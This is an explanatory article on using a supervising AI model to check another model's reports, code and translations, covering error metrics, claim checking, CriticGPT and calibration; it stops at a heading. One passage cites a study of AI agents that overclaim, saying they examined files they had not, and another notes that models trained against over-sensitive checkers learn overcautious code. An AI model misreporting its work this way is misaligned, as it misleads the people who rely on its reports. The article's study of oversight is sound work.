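# Using a second AI model to check AI-generated work before people rely on it

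## What a supervising model does, and how that differs from testing before release

Some organisations that use AI to write reports, software, translations or clinical notes now have a second AI model check the work before anyone relies on it. The *primary model* produces the work. The *supervising model* looks for defects, then flags them, rewrites the draft or sends it to a human reviewer. The person who relies on the work might be a manager who signs a contract based on a report or an engineer who adds code to a product. People remain responsible for the work. In *Can AI Systems Police Themselves?*, Barry (2025) quotes Ann Skeet, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, as saying that when an AI system fails, some person and that person's company will answer for it.

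In a hypothetical case, an analyst in a hospital's purchasing department asks for a report that compares three makers of vaccine refrigerators. The primary model searches the web and the hospital's files and drafts nine pages with citations. On page six, the draft gives one maker's failure rate as 1%, but the test report it cites gives 11%. Before the draft reaches the analyst, the supervising model receives it along with the original request and the cited documents. It compares the two figures and raises a *flag*, which is a claim that a particular piece of output has a particular defect. It also flags a price on page three as out of date. The analyst opens the test report, finds the 11%, corrects page six and changes the recommendation. She then looks up the price, finds that it is current, and leaves page three unchanged.

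Microsoft offers a version of this, called Critique, to customers in its early-access programme. Critique is a feature of Researcher, the report-writing agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot. On the company's community site, gauravanand (2026) describes one model that plans, searches and drafts, and another that acts as an expert reviewer before the final report. According to a Microsoft help page, OpenAI's GPT writes the report and Anthropic's Claude reviews it. Critique improves the draft itself, whereas the hospital's supervising model only added annotations. Changing the draft directly saves the reader from making the corrections, but a wrong correction in a finished report is harder to notice than a wrong flag beside it.

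The role has no settled name. Researchers who have one language model grade another's answers usually call the grader a judge. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, named an earlier checking model CriticGPT, and *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) uses both "reviewer" and "verifier" for the model that now checks the company's code. "Supervision" is also used loosely. Barry's interviewees apply it to people who oversee machines in general. Here it means only a model's routine review of another model's real outputs while that model is in use.

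### Supervision and pre-release evaluation

This loose usage matters because some of these names also refer to a different activity, *pre-release evaluation*. Developers or buyers run a model on chosen tasks before they put it into use, score the results, and decide whether and how to release it. They may well use an AI judge to score the results. The same judge could later review live work with the same instructions, but its job would differ in five ways.

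| | Pre-release evaluation | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| What is under examination | A test set | Each real output |
| When | Before the model goes into use | After the draft, before a person relies on it |
| Is there a known correct answer? | Often | Rarely |
| What follows | A decision about the model: release, restrict, hold back | A flag, a repair or a referral for one item |
| Who acts | The developer or the buying organisation | The user of the work, or a human reviewer |

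Most of the technical difficulty comes from having no correct answer to check against. Someone who writes a test question about refrigerators can look up the failure rate first and mark the model's reply against it. The analyst doesn't have that answer, which is why she commissioned the report. Translation researchers make the same distinction. *Quality expectations of machine translation* (2018) separates evaluation, which compares a machine's output with a reference translation, from estimation, which predicts whether a new text will be translated well. A supervising model does estimation. It has only the request, the draft and whatever evidence it can access, so its verdict can also be wrong.

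A test score measures a model's average performance, so it can't show whether a particular report is sound. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft and OpenAI are making AI research tools smarter*, Researcher with Critique scored 57.4% on DRACO, a benchmark for the accuracy, completeness and objectivity of research reports. A buyer can use that score to compare products, but it is of little use to the analyst with a nine-page draft, because it is the same whether page six is right or wrong. Even if testing showed that 92% of a model's reports were sound, about eight in every hundred would be defective, and she couldn't tell from the score which eight.

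The average may also not hold for her kind of work. Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker (2026), in *LocQE*, studied models that grade machine translations. Two such graders did well at picking the better of two translations on public test data, but neither could do so consistently on commercial material, such as technical documentation and user interface text. Some of the failures would seem trivial to a human translator. For an English sentence with a deliberate blank, COMETKiwi, a widely used grader, gave 78.89 points to the German version that kept the blank and 84.20 to the version that filled it with an invented word. It also could not detect non-breaking spaces, which French typography requires, because its first processing step discards them.

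COMETKiwi is itself a checker, so this evidence applies to supervising models as much as to primary ones. An organisation that installs a supervising model because of its score on a public benchmark repeats the mistake it hoped to guard against. Both models need testing before use, preferably on the kind of documents the organisation handles. The supervising model can then check for individual bad outputs from a model that is good on average, which testing before release cannot do.

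### A checker built for training

Developers also use automatic checkers while training a model. The model attempts a task, the checker scores the attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Based on their work on Codex, OpenAI's coding system, Trębacz and colleagues advise against using that same checker on live output, even though it already exists and already finds faults.

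The paper distinguishes the two checkers by the information each has and the consequences of its mistakes. In training, it prioritizes catching as many errors as possible and accepts an over-sensitive checker, because no engineer has to stop work to investigate a false alarm. The training-time checker can also use extra information about the task, so it can enforce the instructions exactly without guessing their intent. A deployed reviewer faces real code with incomplete specifications and conventions that change over time. Take a function that silently drops duplicate records. If a training task states that duplicates must stay, the checker can mark the function wrong. A company's actual codebase may not say whether duplicates should stay, and dropping them may be the whole purpose of the function. The reviewer has to infer the intent without asserting it too confidently.

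A supervising model also has to be one that people will keep using. Trębacz and colleagues observe that people bypass a slow or noisy defence, even a technically sound one, and they accepted somewhat lower detection in exchange for flags that developers would trust. They also warn that a model that learns to please an over-sensitive checker may start to write overcautious or stylised code, which frustrates the people who receive it. OpenAI therefore trains its reviewer as a separate task. The post presents this as a design judgement and reports no experiment comparing one shared checker with two separate ones, but false alarms clearly do different amounts of harm in training and in review.

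Three other safeguards are easy to confuse with supervision. A content filter blocks forbidden material, such as abuse or instructions for weapons, so it would miss the wrong failure rate in the hospital report. Logging keeps a record for later inspection, but someone may already have acted on the work by then. The third safeguard is a model that decides whether an AI agent may take an action, such as deleting a file or sending a payment, whereas a supervising model judges work that a person is going to use.

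### Why organisations add the check

Organisations use AI to check AI mostly because people can no longer read everything it produces. Trębacz and colleagues observe that coding systems quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly review, and Barry reports the same complaint from offices generally. Alicia Mullery, an analyst at the advisory firm Gartner, told businesses that AI can make mistakes faster than people can catch them. Gartner recommends "two-factor error checking", in which an employee oversees one AI model as it reviews the work of another. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, finds that some business leaders already use one AI tool to check another, under a headline that calls the practice an accident waiting to happen. One serious concern, which Paul McDonagh-Smith of MIT Sloan raised with Barry, is an echo chamber in which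 two models with similar training confidently agree on the same mistake. Even so, an organisation that rejects AI checking still has to decide how to handle the output its staff can't review.

Besides volume, another reason is that sometimes the reader could not do the check even with time to spare. Specia and Turchi (2009) described this problem in machine translation long before chatbots. To judge a translation, the user has to read it and the original, which takes a lot of time and is impossible for someone who does not know the original language. Many readers of AI-written work are in a similar position. For example, a manager who asked for a piece of software because she cannot program cannot check the code herself.

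### A precedent from machine translation

The closest precedent also comes from translation. Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues worked on the problem in *Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation* (2004), and the field later settled on the name *quality estimation*. *Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation* (2019) defines it as predicting the quality of a machine translation at run-time, without a human reference translation. The uses it lists are helping to decide whether a text is fit to publish as it stands or needs a professional editor, warning readers that a translation is unreliable, and picking the best of several candidate translations.

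Researchers long treated estimating the quality of a machine translation as predicting a number, usually the amount of editing a sentence would need. Zhou, Chelba and Li (2020), in *Practical Perspectives on Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, looked at how customers in industry used these predictions and found that most had little interest in the number and wanted to know which sentences they could use and which they had to send to an editor. If a company edits every sentence with a predicted edit rate above 0.3, sentences at 0.5 and 0.7 both go to an editor, and a model that gets better at telling them apart saves no work. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained their models to give a yes-or-no answer, which is also what a supervising model has to give about a report.

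Garland and Berger (2026), in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, describe the risk that remains after such a triage. Human editors see only the segments (usually sentences) that the estimator sends them, so errors in the other segments stay in the published text. Garland and Berger also scored estimators on a scale where 1 means that the estimator separates faulty from faultless segments perfectly and 0.5 means that it does no better than guessing. GEMBA-MQM, an estimator that uses a large language model, scored 0.833 on English-to-German output from the lowest-ranked of three translation systems, but 0.690 on output from the top-ranked system, which used GPT-4. The other estimators that did better than guessing showed the same decline. Three translation systems per language pair are a small sample, and Garland and Berger say only that better translation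 will likely make estimation harder. If the pattern holds elsewhere, an organisation that upgrades its primary model should expect fewer defects, but also more difficulty detecting those that remain.

Supervision is only partly like estimating translation quality. A translation estimator has the complete original beside each sentence, whereas no single document contains everything that a research report should say. Many estimators return only a score, while a supervising model can describe the suspected errors in words. Finding errors also doesn't guarantee that a check is useful. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 42 professional editors correct machine translations with the likely errors highlighted. How much the highlights helped depended heavily on the subject area, the language and the editor's speed. Whether people or software had placed the highlights made only a modest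 difference.

### Counting what the check catches

An invented example, used from here on, illustrates the terms needed to judge a supervising model. An organisation's primary model writes 1,000 reports, and 80 contain a serious defect. The *base rate*, the share of outputs that are defective before any check, is therefore 8%. The supervising model flags 102 reports, of which 56 are defective. For simplicity, the example counts each report once, however many defects it has, and assumes that the flag on each of the 56 identifies a real defect.

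| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Sound | 46 | 874 | 920 |
| Total | 102 | 898 | 1,000 |

The rest is subtraction. Of the 80 defective reports the supervising model caught 56, which leaves 24 *misses*, real defects without a flag. Of its 102 flags 56 were right, which leaves 46 *false alarms*, flags on something that is not a defect. Two ratios summarise the result:

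- *Recall* is the share of real defects that the supervising model flags: 56 ÷ 80 = 70%.
- *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct: 56 ÷ 102 = 55%.

Low precision wastes the time of whoever investigates the flags, and low recall leaves more defects in the unflagged reports that people rely on. Suppose a careful human review takes half an hour. Reading all 1,000 reports would take 500 hours, while reading only the 102 flagged ones would take 51. If the reviewers repaired every defect they met, which is optimistic, the number of defective reports would fall from 80 to 24, a 70% reduction for about a tenth of the reading. An unflagged report would still have a 2.7% chance of being defective (24 ÷ 898), compared with 8% before the check. Trębacz and colleagues warn of a serious risk that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee.

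We know all four inner cells only because the example is invented. A real organisation sees its 102 flags and, once people have looked into them, learns that 56 were right and 46 wrong. To find the 24 cases the supervising model missed, someone has to review the reports it passed.

Overall accuracy is nearly useless as a measure here. The supervising model classified 930 of the 1,000 reports correctly, or 93%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 92%.

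Published figures also need care because writers count different outcomes. Garland and Berger count errors, as the running example does, while Zhou and colleagues count good translations. When Zhou and colleagues report 50–60% recall at 90% precision, they mean that their model recognised 50–60% of the good sentences and that 90% of the sentences it approved were good. Scored this way, the supervising model in the example has a precision of 97% (874 ÷ 898) and a recall of 95% (874 ÷ 920), with the same 1,000 reports and the same 24 misses. The figures from Zhou and colleagues also come from German-to-English text. In the opposite direction, on a different subject area, recall on the test data was below 20% at the same precision.

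Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the supervising model. In the example, the model wrongly flags 5% of sound reports (46 ÷ 920). Suppose the same model checks 1,000 reports from a better primary model, which produces only 20 defective ones. If it still catches 70% of defective reports and flags 5% of sound ones, it raises 14 correct flags and 49 false alarms. Precision drops from 55% to 22% because there are fewer defects to find and more sound reports to flag wrongly. A precision figure from one organisation or primary model is therefore a poor guide to precision at another organisation or with a newer model, unless the base rates are similar.

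## How a supervising model finds a defect

To find a defect, a supervising model has to compare the draft with something else, such as a source document, a written list of standards, the result of running code, or what the model learned in training. Which defects it can find depends on what it compares the draft with. For example, comparing the draft with a test report it cites will expose a miscopied failure rate, but not a mistake in the report itself.

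### Checking claims against sources

*Claim checking* takes a draft and a set of sources and returns a verdict on each factual claim. It comes from automated fact-checking, which *ElementCheck* (2026) divides into finding the claims, retrieving evidence and predicting a verdict. The paper credits FActScore, a method from 2023, with first checking long texts by breaking them into *atomic claims*, statements that each contain a single fact. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes a typical version:

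1. Software splits the text into sentences, and a language model lists the atomic claims in each one.
2. A search finds relevant Wikipedia pages, cuts them into chunks and keeps the five most pertinent.
3. A language model reads the claim beside those chunks and labels it "supported" or "not supported".

The hospital in the earlier example would search the report's cited documents and its own files instead of Wikipedia.

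Splitting a draft into claims needs care because the later steps use each claim without the paragraph around it. "It stays cold for 40 hours without power" can't be checked until someone replaces "it" with the name of the refrigerator. *MaxIM* (2026), a study of automatic summaries, uses a prompt that tells the model to write each claim as a complete sentence, replace pronouns with nouns and leave out no facts. Even so, a split can lose a condition. If the draft says that a refrigerator fails in 1% of cases in rooms below 25°C, and the extracted claim omits the room temperature, the checker may wrongly flag a correct sentence. Long documents also contain many claims, and each one requires more searching and comparison.

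Claim checking can't find a mistake that the draft copies from its source. It also can't find omissions. If the report never mentions a safety warning about one of the refrigerators, there is no claim to check. It doesn't test the reasoning either, so a draft can draw a bad recommendation from true statements. A label of "not supported" may mean that the source contradicts the claim or that the search failed to find the right page. The person who receives the flag needs to know which, because a contradicted claim needs to be corrected, while a failed search means the source should be checked again.

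### Small classifiers for the comparison

Researchers have trained small classifiers specifically for the comparison in the last step, which doesn't need a large general-purpose model. A classifier takes a claim and a passage and scores how well the passage supports the claim. It can do this quickly for every sentence of a long report.

Researchers often compare their checkers with MiniCheck, a classifier whose developers made its training examples in two ways, according to *FaithLens* (2025). They had a model write documents to go with given claims, so that the classifier would have to check several facts against several sentences. They also generated claims from documents that people had written and paired those claims with portions of the text. *InFi-Check* (2026) links each claim in its training examples to the sentences that support it and adds a justification, so that a checker trained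 on them can explain its verdict.

*HalluGuard* (2025) compares such classifiers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing would score 50%. The version of MiniCheck with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 77.4%. Qwen3-32B, a general model more than four times its size, scored 77.6%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77.2%. On ExpertQA, the part of the collection that covers questions from specialist fields, MiniCheck scored only 59.2%. The two general models did hardly better there, so a larger model would not have solved the problem.

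MiniCheck's developers built that collection, so results on other material are more informative. *FISCAL* (2025) tested the same classifier on three sets of financial claims, and it classified 71.7%, 69.2% and 58.6% correctly. One of the sets was the FISCAL researchers' own, and they were promoting their own financial version, which did better on all three. Still, their results give a buyer in finance little reason to rely on MiniCheck's average score.

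A classifier has the same blind spots as claim checking, and some others. It judges only the passage it receives, and if it returns only a score, the reader doesn't know what is wrong. It also has more trouble with claims that require several steps of reasoning. Suppose a report says that the cheaper of two refrigerators fails twice as often as the more expensive one. To check this, the classifier must find two prices and two failure rates, match them up and divide. FaithLens cites research in which a small trained model did much worse than larger ones on claims that needed complex reasoning, although further training on multi-step examples helped a great deal. It therefore makes sense to use a small classifier to screen simple claims and a stronger model to check the rest.

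### Judging against a list of defects

Some defects, such as a rude product page or legal advice too vague to follow, don't contradict any source. To catch these, an organisation can write a *rubric*, a list that defines each standard or type of defect. The supervising model receives the rubric along with the draft and any background documents, and returns a verdict on each item.

Duan and Li (2026), in *TADDLE*, apply this method to peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess one another's papers before publication. A careless human reviewer tends to write something short and generic. AI-written reviews are fluent whether or not they are any good, so length and politeness no longer help an editor to tell them apart. Duan and Li's system, also called TADDLE, looks for six types of defect and demands a particular kind of evidence for each:

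| Defect | Evidence TADDLE requires |
|---|---|
| Misreads the paper | A passage of the paper that contradicts the review |
| Overlooks something in the paper | The passage that already answers the criticism |
| Makes an unsupported criticism | A check of the paper that finds nothing to support it |
| Uses hostile language | The hostile words, and a finding that they contain no valid academic concern |
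| Applies a biased standard | The biased words, and the type of bias |
| Gives no help with revision | The vague criticism, and a finding that it suggests no usable change |

A planning model reads the review and the paper's abstract, picks out the factual claims, criticisms and expressions of attitude, and sends them to four tools. Each tool is the same model with different instructions. VERIFY compares claims with the paper, and CORRECT classifies the errors that VERIFY finds. COMPLETE looks for usable suggestions, and TRANSFORM looks for bias and hostility. A smaller model, which Duan and Li trained on experts' verdicts, then reads all the findings and makes the final decision.

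Duan and Li tested TADDLE on 90 AI-written reviews, 28 of which experts had judged deficient. Over repeated runs, it classified 90.00% of the reviews correctly and had a recall of 74.76%, which means it caught about 21 of the 28 deficient reviews, with about two false alarms. Its lead over the best competing system was not statistically significant on such a small test. When Duan and Li replaced the trained final model with an untrained one that received evidence from the same four tools, the new model flagged nearly everything. Recall rose to 92.86%, but accuracy fell to 38.44%. The model needed examples of expert judgements, as well as the evidence, to learn how bad a review had to be before experts would call it deficient.

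The experts did not always agree with each other, either. Two annotators labelled the same 90 reviews, and Duan and Li measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.94 for hostile language but only 0.38 for misreadings of the paper. A supervising model can't be more consistent with the experts than they are with one another, so an organisation that writes a rubric should first check whether its own staff apply it the same way.

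A rubric also directs the supervising model to the defects on the list, so it may miss others. TADDLE sees only short written descriptions of a paper's figures and summaries of its appendices, so it could easily miss an error in a review about one point on a graph. Duan and Li also produced their test reviews by telling models to include particular defects, and they acknowledge that AI reviews in practice may differ. Checking this thoroughly took an average of about 11 minutes and 160,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per check.

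In software, rubrics can supply a reviewing model with knowledge that only a few colleagues have. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, describes how teams can give OpenAI's code reviewer a file of local rules, such as which customer data must stay out of the logs. On a test set with known violations, the reviewer found 98% of the required defects with the rules and 58.3% without them. Some gain was inevitable because the test covered those same rules, but the result also shows that a capable model can miss many defects a team cares about when it doesn't have the team's rules. Broad rules caused many unnecessary flags, and Srikanth recommends a few narrow ones that state what to protect and what the author may safely do instead.

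### Checking by execution

A supervising model can check code and calculations by running them, if it has the code or the underlying data and somewhere safe to run it. To test code, it identifies a possible fault, runs the code on an input that would expose that fault, and compares the result with the expected one. If a report says that costs fell by 40%, from €250 to €175, the model can divide the €75 difference by €250 and find that the fall was 30%. Someone else can reproduce these results, so they are stronger evidence than an opinion about how the code looks.

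The model can't learn what code ought to do just by running it. A test can show that the function in the earlier example drops duplicate records, but not whether the company wants it to. Running the code also checks only the inputs the model tries, so the model may miss a fault that appears only on 29 February if it doesn't test that date.

A change can break code that the model cannot run. Srikanth describes a one-line change to the name of a notification sent by one of OpenAI's programs. The program still compiles and runs without errors, but other programs that rely on the old name would stop receiving the notification. OpenAI's team had a written rule to preserve that family of names, which tells a reviewer about a problem that running the program would not reveal.

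### CriticGPT

OpenAI's code reviewer now combines these methods, but its predecessor, CriticGPT, could only read the work it checked. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., June 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that took a question and an answer and commented on particular passages of the answer. OpenAI built it for the people who rate ChatGPT's answers as part of its training, who were starting to miss errors in the code they had to judge.

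To reward a critic for finding bugs during training, someone has to know where the bugs are, and nobody has a complete list for ordinary code. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to add subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. Errors inserted on purpose to measure how well they are detected are called *seeded defects*. To avoid bugs that were too easy to find, the contractors also checked that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

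The contractors then ranked several critiques of the code they had altered. McAleese and colleagues used these rankings to train a second model to predict which critiques people would prefer, and they adjusted CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly. In use, CriticGPT produced 28 candidate critiques for each answer, and a formula selected one by weighing its predicted score against the number of problems it raised. Versions trained without seeded defects did much worse, probably because the contractors agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to look for.

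On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. On seeded bugs, they preferred them in more than 80%. The human critics were the contractors OpenAI used for ChatGPT's training, who typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues accept that some people could surely do better. The "natural" errors were ones that a human rater had already noticed, which made the test easier, and the 63% doesn't measure how often CriticGPT would find errors that people overlook.

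CriticGPT also invented bugs, less often than ChatGPT did on the same task but much more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues describe the rate as still quite high. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include a false one.

In one experiment, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them and add their own. These teams found many more of the problems than people working alone. They found about as many as CriticGPT alone, but made fewer trivial complaints and reported fewer invented bugs than it did. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added any, so they apparently helped mainly by filtering CriticGPT's comments.

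In another experiment, which went beyond code, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, and asked a second person to check wherever it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, the second person found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In the other 76%, the second person spent time on a critique that made no substantial difference. Second raters working without critiques marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree, but the comparison is loose because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had picked out. Still, CriticGPT found real faults in work that had already passed a human check, mostly on tasks unlike the ones it had trained on.

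### From reading a snippet to reviewing a project

CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code. Real software spreads across many files, and engineers usually work on it through *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that someone reviews before they become part of the project. Trębacz and colleagues considered CriticGPT unsuitable for this work. They note that most earlier attempts at automatic review gave the model only the changed lines, perhaps with a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but the model can't check how the change affects the rest of the project.

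Suppose an engineer changes a function so that it returns prices in cents instead of euros. The changed lines may be correct, but the invoicing code in another file still treats the result as euros and will now charge customers a hundred times too much. A reviewer needs more than the changed lines to discover this. If it has access to the whole repository, which holds all the project's files, it can search for every use of the function and run the invoicing tests.

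OpenAI's 2025 reviewer works in this second way. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), it compares the stated purpose of a pull request with what the change does, traces the connections to other parts of the project, and runs the code and its tests. OpenAI also trained the model specifically to review code and find critical faults.

To see whether this helped, OpenAI had experienced engineers judge the models' comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Trębacz and colleagues report that GPT-5, given only the changed lines and a standard prompt, made many valuable comments but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, the same model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. The specially trained model did better still, and its comments were less likely to be wrong or unimportant.

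In OpenAI's comparison, giving the model repository access and the ability to run code reduced both misses and false alarms. A stricter instruction usually reduces one but increases the other. More evidence can reduce both because the model no longer has to guess how the rest of the project uses a function. However, OpenAI made both changes together, so the comparison can't separate their effects, and it was evaluating its own product.

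Trębacz and colleagues also argue that checking a change can take less computation than writing it, because the writer has to find a solution that works in every respect, while the reviewer needs to find only one way it fails. In their test, the reviewer found a large share of known serious problems with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. More computation mainly reduced false alarms and improved the reviewer's estimates of its own certainty. With less computation, performance dropped faster on AI-written code than on human-written code, so limiting the reviewer's computation is riskier when the code was written by AI. The test counted only problems that people had already confirmed, so any new ones the reviewer found didn't count towards its score.

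### How confident is the model?

All these methods can produce doubtful verdicts, so each flag should come with an estimate of how likely it is to be right. The simplest way to get one is to ask the model. The model's estimates are useful only if they are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the flags it marks as 80% certain are correct.

Models are usually too confident. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues, in which models mostly gave confidence levels between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Small models can be worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, gave nearly the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. According to *Position* (2026), reinforcement learning, in which a model learns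 from rewards, can make a model's confidence match its accuracy less closely.

A second way is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its answers, and count how often it gives the same verdict. For example, it might call a claim unsupported in nine runs out of ten. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used repetition to test an AI judge. Each case involved an AI agent that had not looked at all the files it was supposed to examine, and the judge had to decide whether the agent had admitted this, left it out or claimed otherwise. The judge assessed each of 774 cases eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of them.

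If a model gives the same verdict on repeated runs, another run would probably give it too, but the verdict may still be wrong. For example, a model that misreads a table the same way every time will keep giving the same verdict. Having the model express more uncertainty may not help either. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tried three measures of a model's confidence in its answers and reworded the least confident answers to sound uncertain. This did little to help people spot the errors, because the models were often confident in answers that were wrong.

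Some systems also use the probability that a model assigns to each word as it writes. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating this probability as interchangeable with the model's stated confidence, since either can be well calibrated when the other is not. A dashboard that shows "confidence: 90%" should therefore state the number's source.

An organisation can correct the supervising model's stated confidence by comparing it with results. It can take flags that people have already investigated, group them by stated confidence and work out what share of each group was correct. If people confirmed only 130 of 200 flags marked as at least 90% certain, the organisation should give the next flag in that group a confidence of 65%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) finds that combining repeated sampling with stated confidence can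 help, but that better prompts alone do not reliably fix overconfidence. It also notes that calibration is sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so the organisation should repeat the comparison whenever it rewrites the prompt.

### What a useful flag contains

A good flag lets the reader check it quickly. It contains the location of the defect, a description of it and the evidence for it. It also includes what will happen if nobody fixes the defect, how serious that would be and how likely the flag is to be correct.

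OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* sets out a format in which each flag has a title of no more than 80 characters, an explanation, a file name with line numbers, a priority from 0 to 3 and a confidence score from 0 to 1. There are no separate fields for evidence and consequences, so the model has to include them in the explanation. The instructions warn the model that its comments will be rejected if the line numbers are wrong. Accurate line numbers matter because an engineer who follows a flag to the wrong line may reasonably conclude that the whole flag is wrong.

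Severity and confidence need separate fields because a problem's severity often doesn't match the model's confidence that it exists. A model can report a spelling mistake with high confidence and a fault that would delete customer records with only moderate confidence, but the possible data loss deserves attention first. On the code-hosting site GitHub, OpenAI's reviewer shows only problems in the two most serious categories, P0 and P1.

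A flag may also suggest a repair. In Srikanth's example of the renamed notification, a sample flag identifies the programs that depend on the old name. It recommends keeping the name or adding a second notification that works with those programs, and cites the team's written rule. The author can then check the rule instead of relying on the model's claim.

### A wrong figure, from claim to flag

Suppose a conference organiser asks a primary model for a report on tools that check peer reviews. The draft cites Duan and Li for this sentence: "TADDLE detects 90% of deficient AI-written reviews, so editors need not read the reviews it passes." Their paper does include the figure 90.00% next to TADDLE's name, so a supervising model that only looked for a matching number would accept the sentence.

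To check claims, the supervising model first separates facts from advice. Here, the advice to editors depends on the factual claim that TADDLE detects 90% of deficient AI-written reviews, so the model records that connection and checks the claim first.

Next, the supervising model retrieves the paper's results table and the paragraph that defines the measures. The table gives an accuracy of 90.00% and a recall of 74.76%. Recall is the share of deficient reviews that TADDLE detects, so the draft mistakenly used the accuracy figure when it said that TADDLE detects 90% of them. TADDLE misses about 25 of every 100 deficient reviews, rather than the 10 implied by the draft.

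The supervising model repeats the comparison ten times and reaches the same verdict each time. In this invented case, people had confirmed 47 of the organisation's last 50 unanimous flags on misquoted figures, so the system reports a confidence of 94% instead of 100%. The organiser receives this flag beside the sentence:

| Part of the flag | Content |
|---|---|
| Location | Page 4, second paragraph, "detects 90% of deficient AI-written reviews" |
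| Defect | The draft gives accuracy as if it were recall |
| Evidence | Duan and Li's main results table: accuracy 90.00%, recall 74.76% |
| Consequence | Editors who follow the advice would overlook about 25 of every 100 deficient reviews, not 10 |
| Severity | High, because the recommendation depends on the figure |
| Confidence | 94%, based on earlier flags of the same kind |

The organiser can confirm the mistake in a minute by checking the table in the paper. Changing "90%" to "75%" corrects the figure, but the second half of the sentence also needs rewriting, because if the tool misses a quarter of the deficient reviews, there is little reason to stop reading the ones it passes.

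## Choosing the model that does the checking

An organisation that wants a supervising model has four main options. It can give the primary model a new prompt and ask it to review the draft. It can use a version of the same base model trained for review, as OpenAI does for code. It can use a model from another developer, as Microsoft does when it has Claude review GPT's reports. Or it can use a small model that does one kind of check, such as the support classifiers described earlier.

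| Option | Cost | Speed | Access to context | Errors it is likely to share with the primary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new prompt | One more run per draft, nothing to train | Slow if it rereads the sources | Everything the primary model could see | Most false beliefs |
| Same base model, trained for review | Training first, then one run per draft | Similar, and faster on a smaller computing budget, but with more misses | Everything the primary model could see | Most false beliefs, unless the training corrects them |
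| Another developer's model | A second contract, then one run per draft | Similar | Whatever the organisation lets a second supplier see | Many false beliefs, but usually fewer |
| Small specialised model | Very little per check, after training | Fastest | Usually one claim and one passage | Few, if it judges only the passage, but it makes more errors of its own |

The cost of a check depends more on how much the model reads than on who developed it, because any large model has to read the draft, open the sources and reason about them. Training a reviewer adds an upfront cost, because someone has to supply examples of real defects, as the contractors did for CriticGPT. If the supervising model comes from another developer, the hospital may not want that second company to receive its purchasing files. The model then won't have the test report that would show the failure rate is wrong.

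### Slips and false beliefs

The best option depends partly on why the primary model goes wrong. A *slip* is a mistake the model had the knowledge to avoid, such as copying a failure rate of 11% as 1%. A *false belief* is an error the model learned in training. Suppose the refrigerator report states, without a citation, that the vaccines keep at up to 10°C, when the correct limit is 8°C. If the primary model learned the wrong figure, it will probably miss the error when it reviews the draft. Another developer's model will miss it too if it learned the same figure. Only outside evidence, such as the manufacturer's storage instructions, would then expose the mistake.

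A model can catch its own errors, especially when the text appears to be someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested models on the same errors in their own output and in text from someone else. On average, they failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in the other text. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was 41.4%. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" to the output reduced this blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that the models were able to correct the errors but didn't. Presenting the draft as somebody else's work in a separate session is an easy way to make use of that ability.

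The running example shows how much the distinction can matter. Of the 1,000 invented reports, 80 are defective. Suppose that 40 of the defects are slips and 40 are false beliefs, and that the two candidate models have these equally invented catch rates:

| | Slips caught | False beliefs caught | Total caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 36 of 40 (90%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 44 | 36 |
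| Different model | 32 of 40 (80%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 56 | 24 |

The same model catches a few false beliefs because it sometimes opens a source that contradicts them. Its recall is 55%, compared with 70% for the different model. At these catch rates, the two models would tie if 64 of the 80 defects were slips, and the same model would catch more if the number of slips were higher.

An organisation can estimate what share of its defects are slips by testing defects that people have already confirmed. It can ask the primary model about each disputed fact several times, in a new session and without the draft. If the model usually gives the right answer, the defect was probably a slip.

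### How often models make the same mistake

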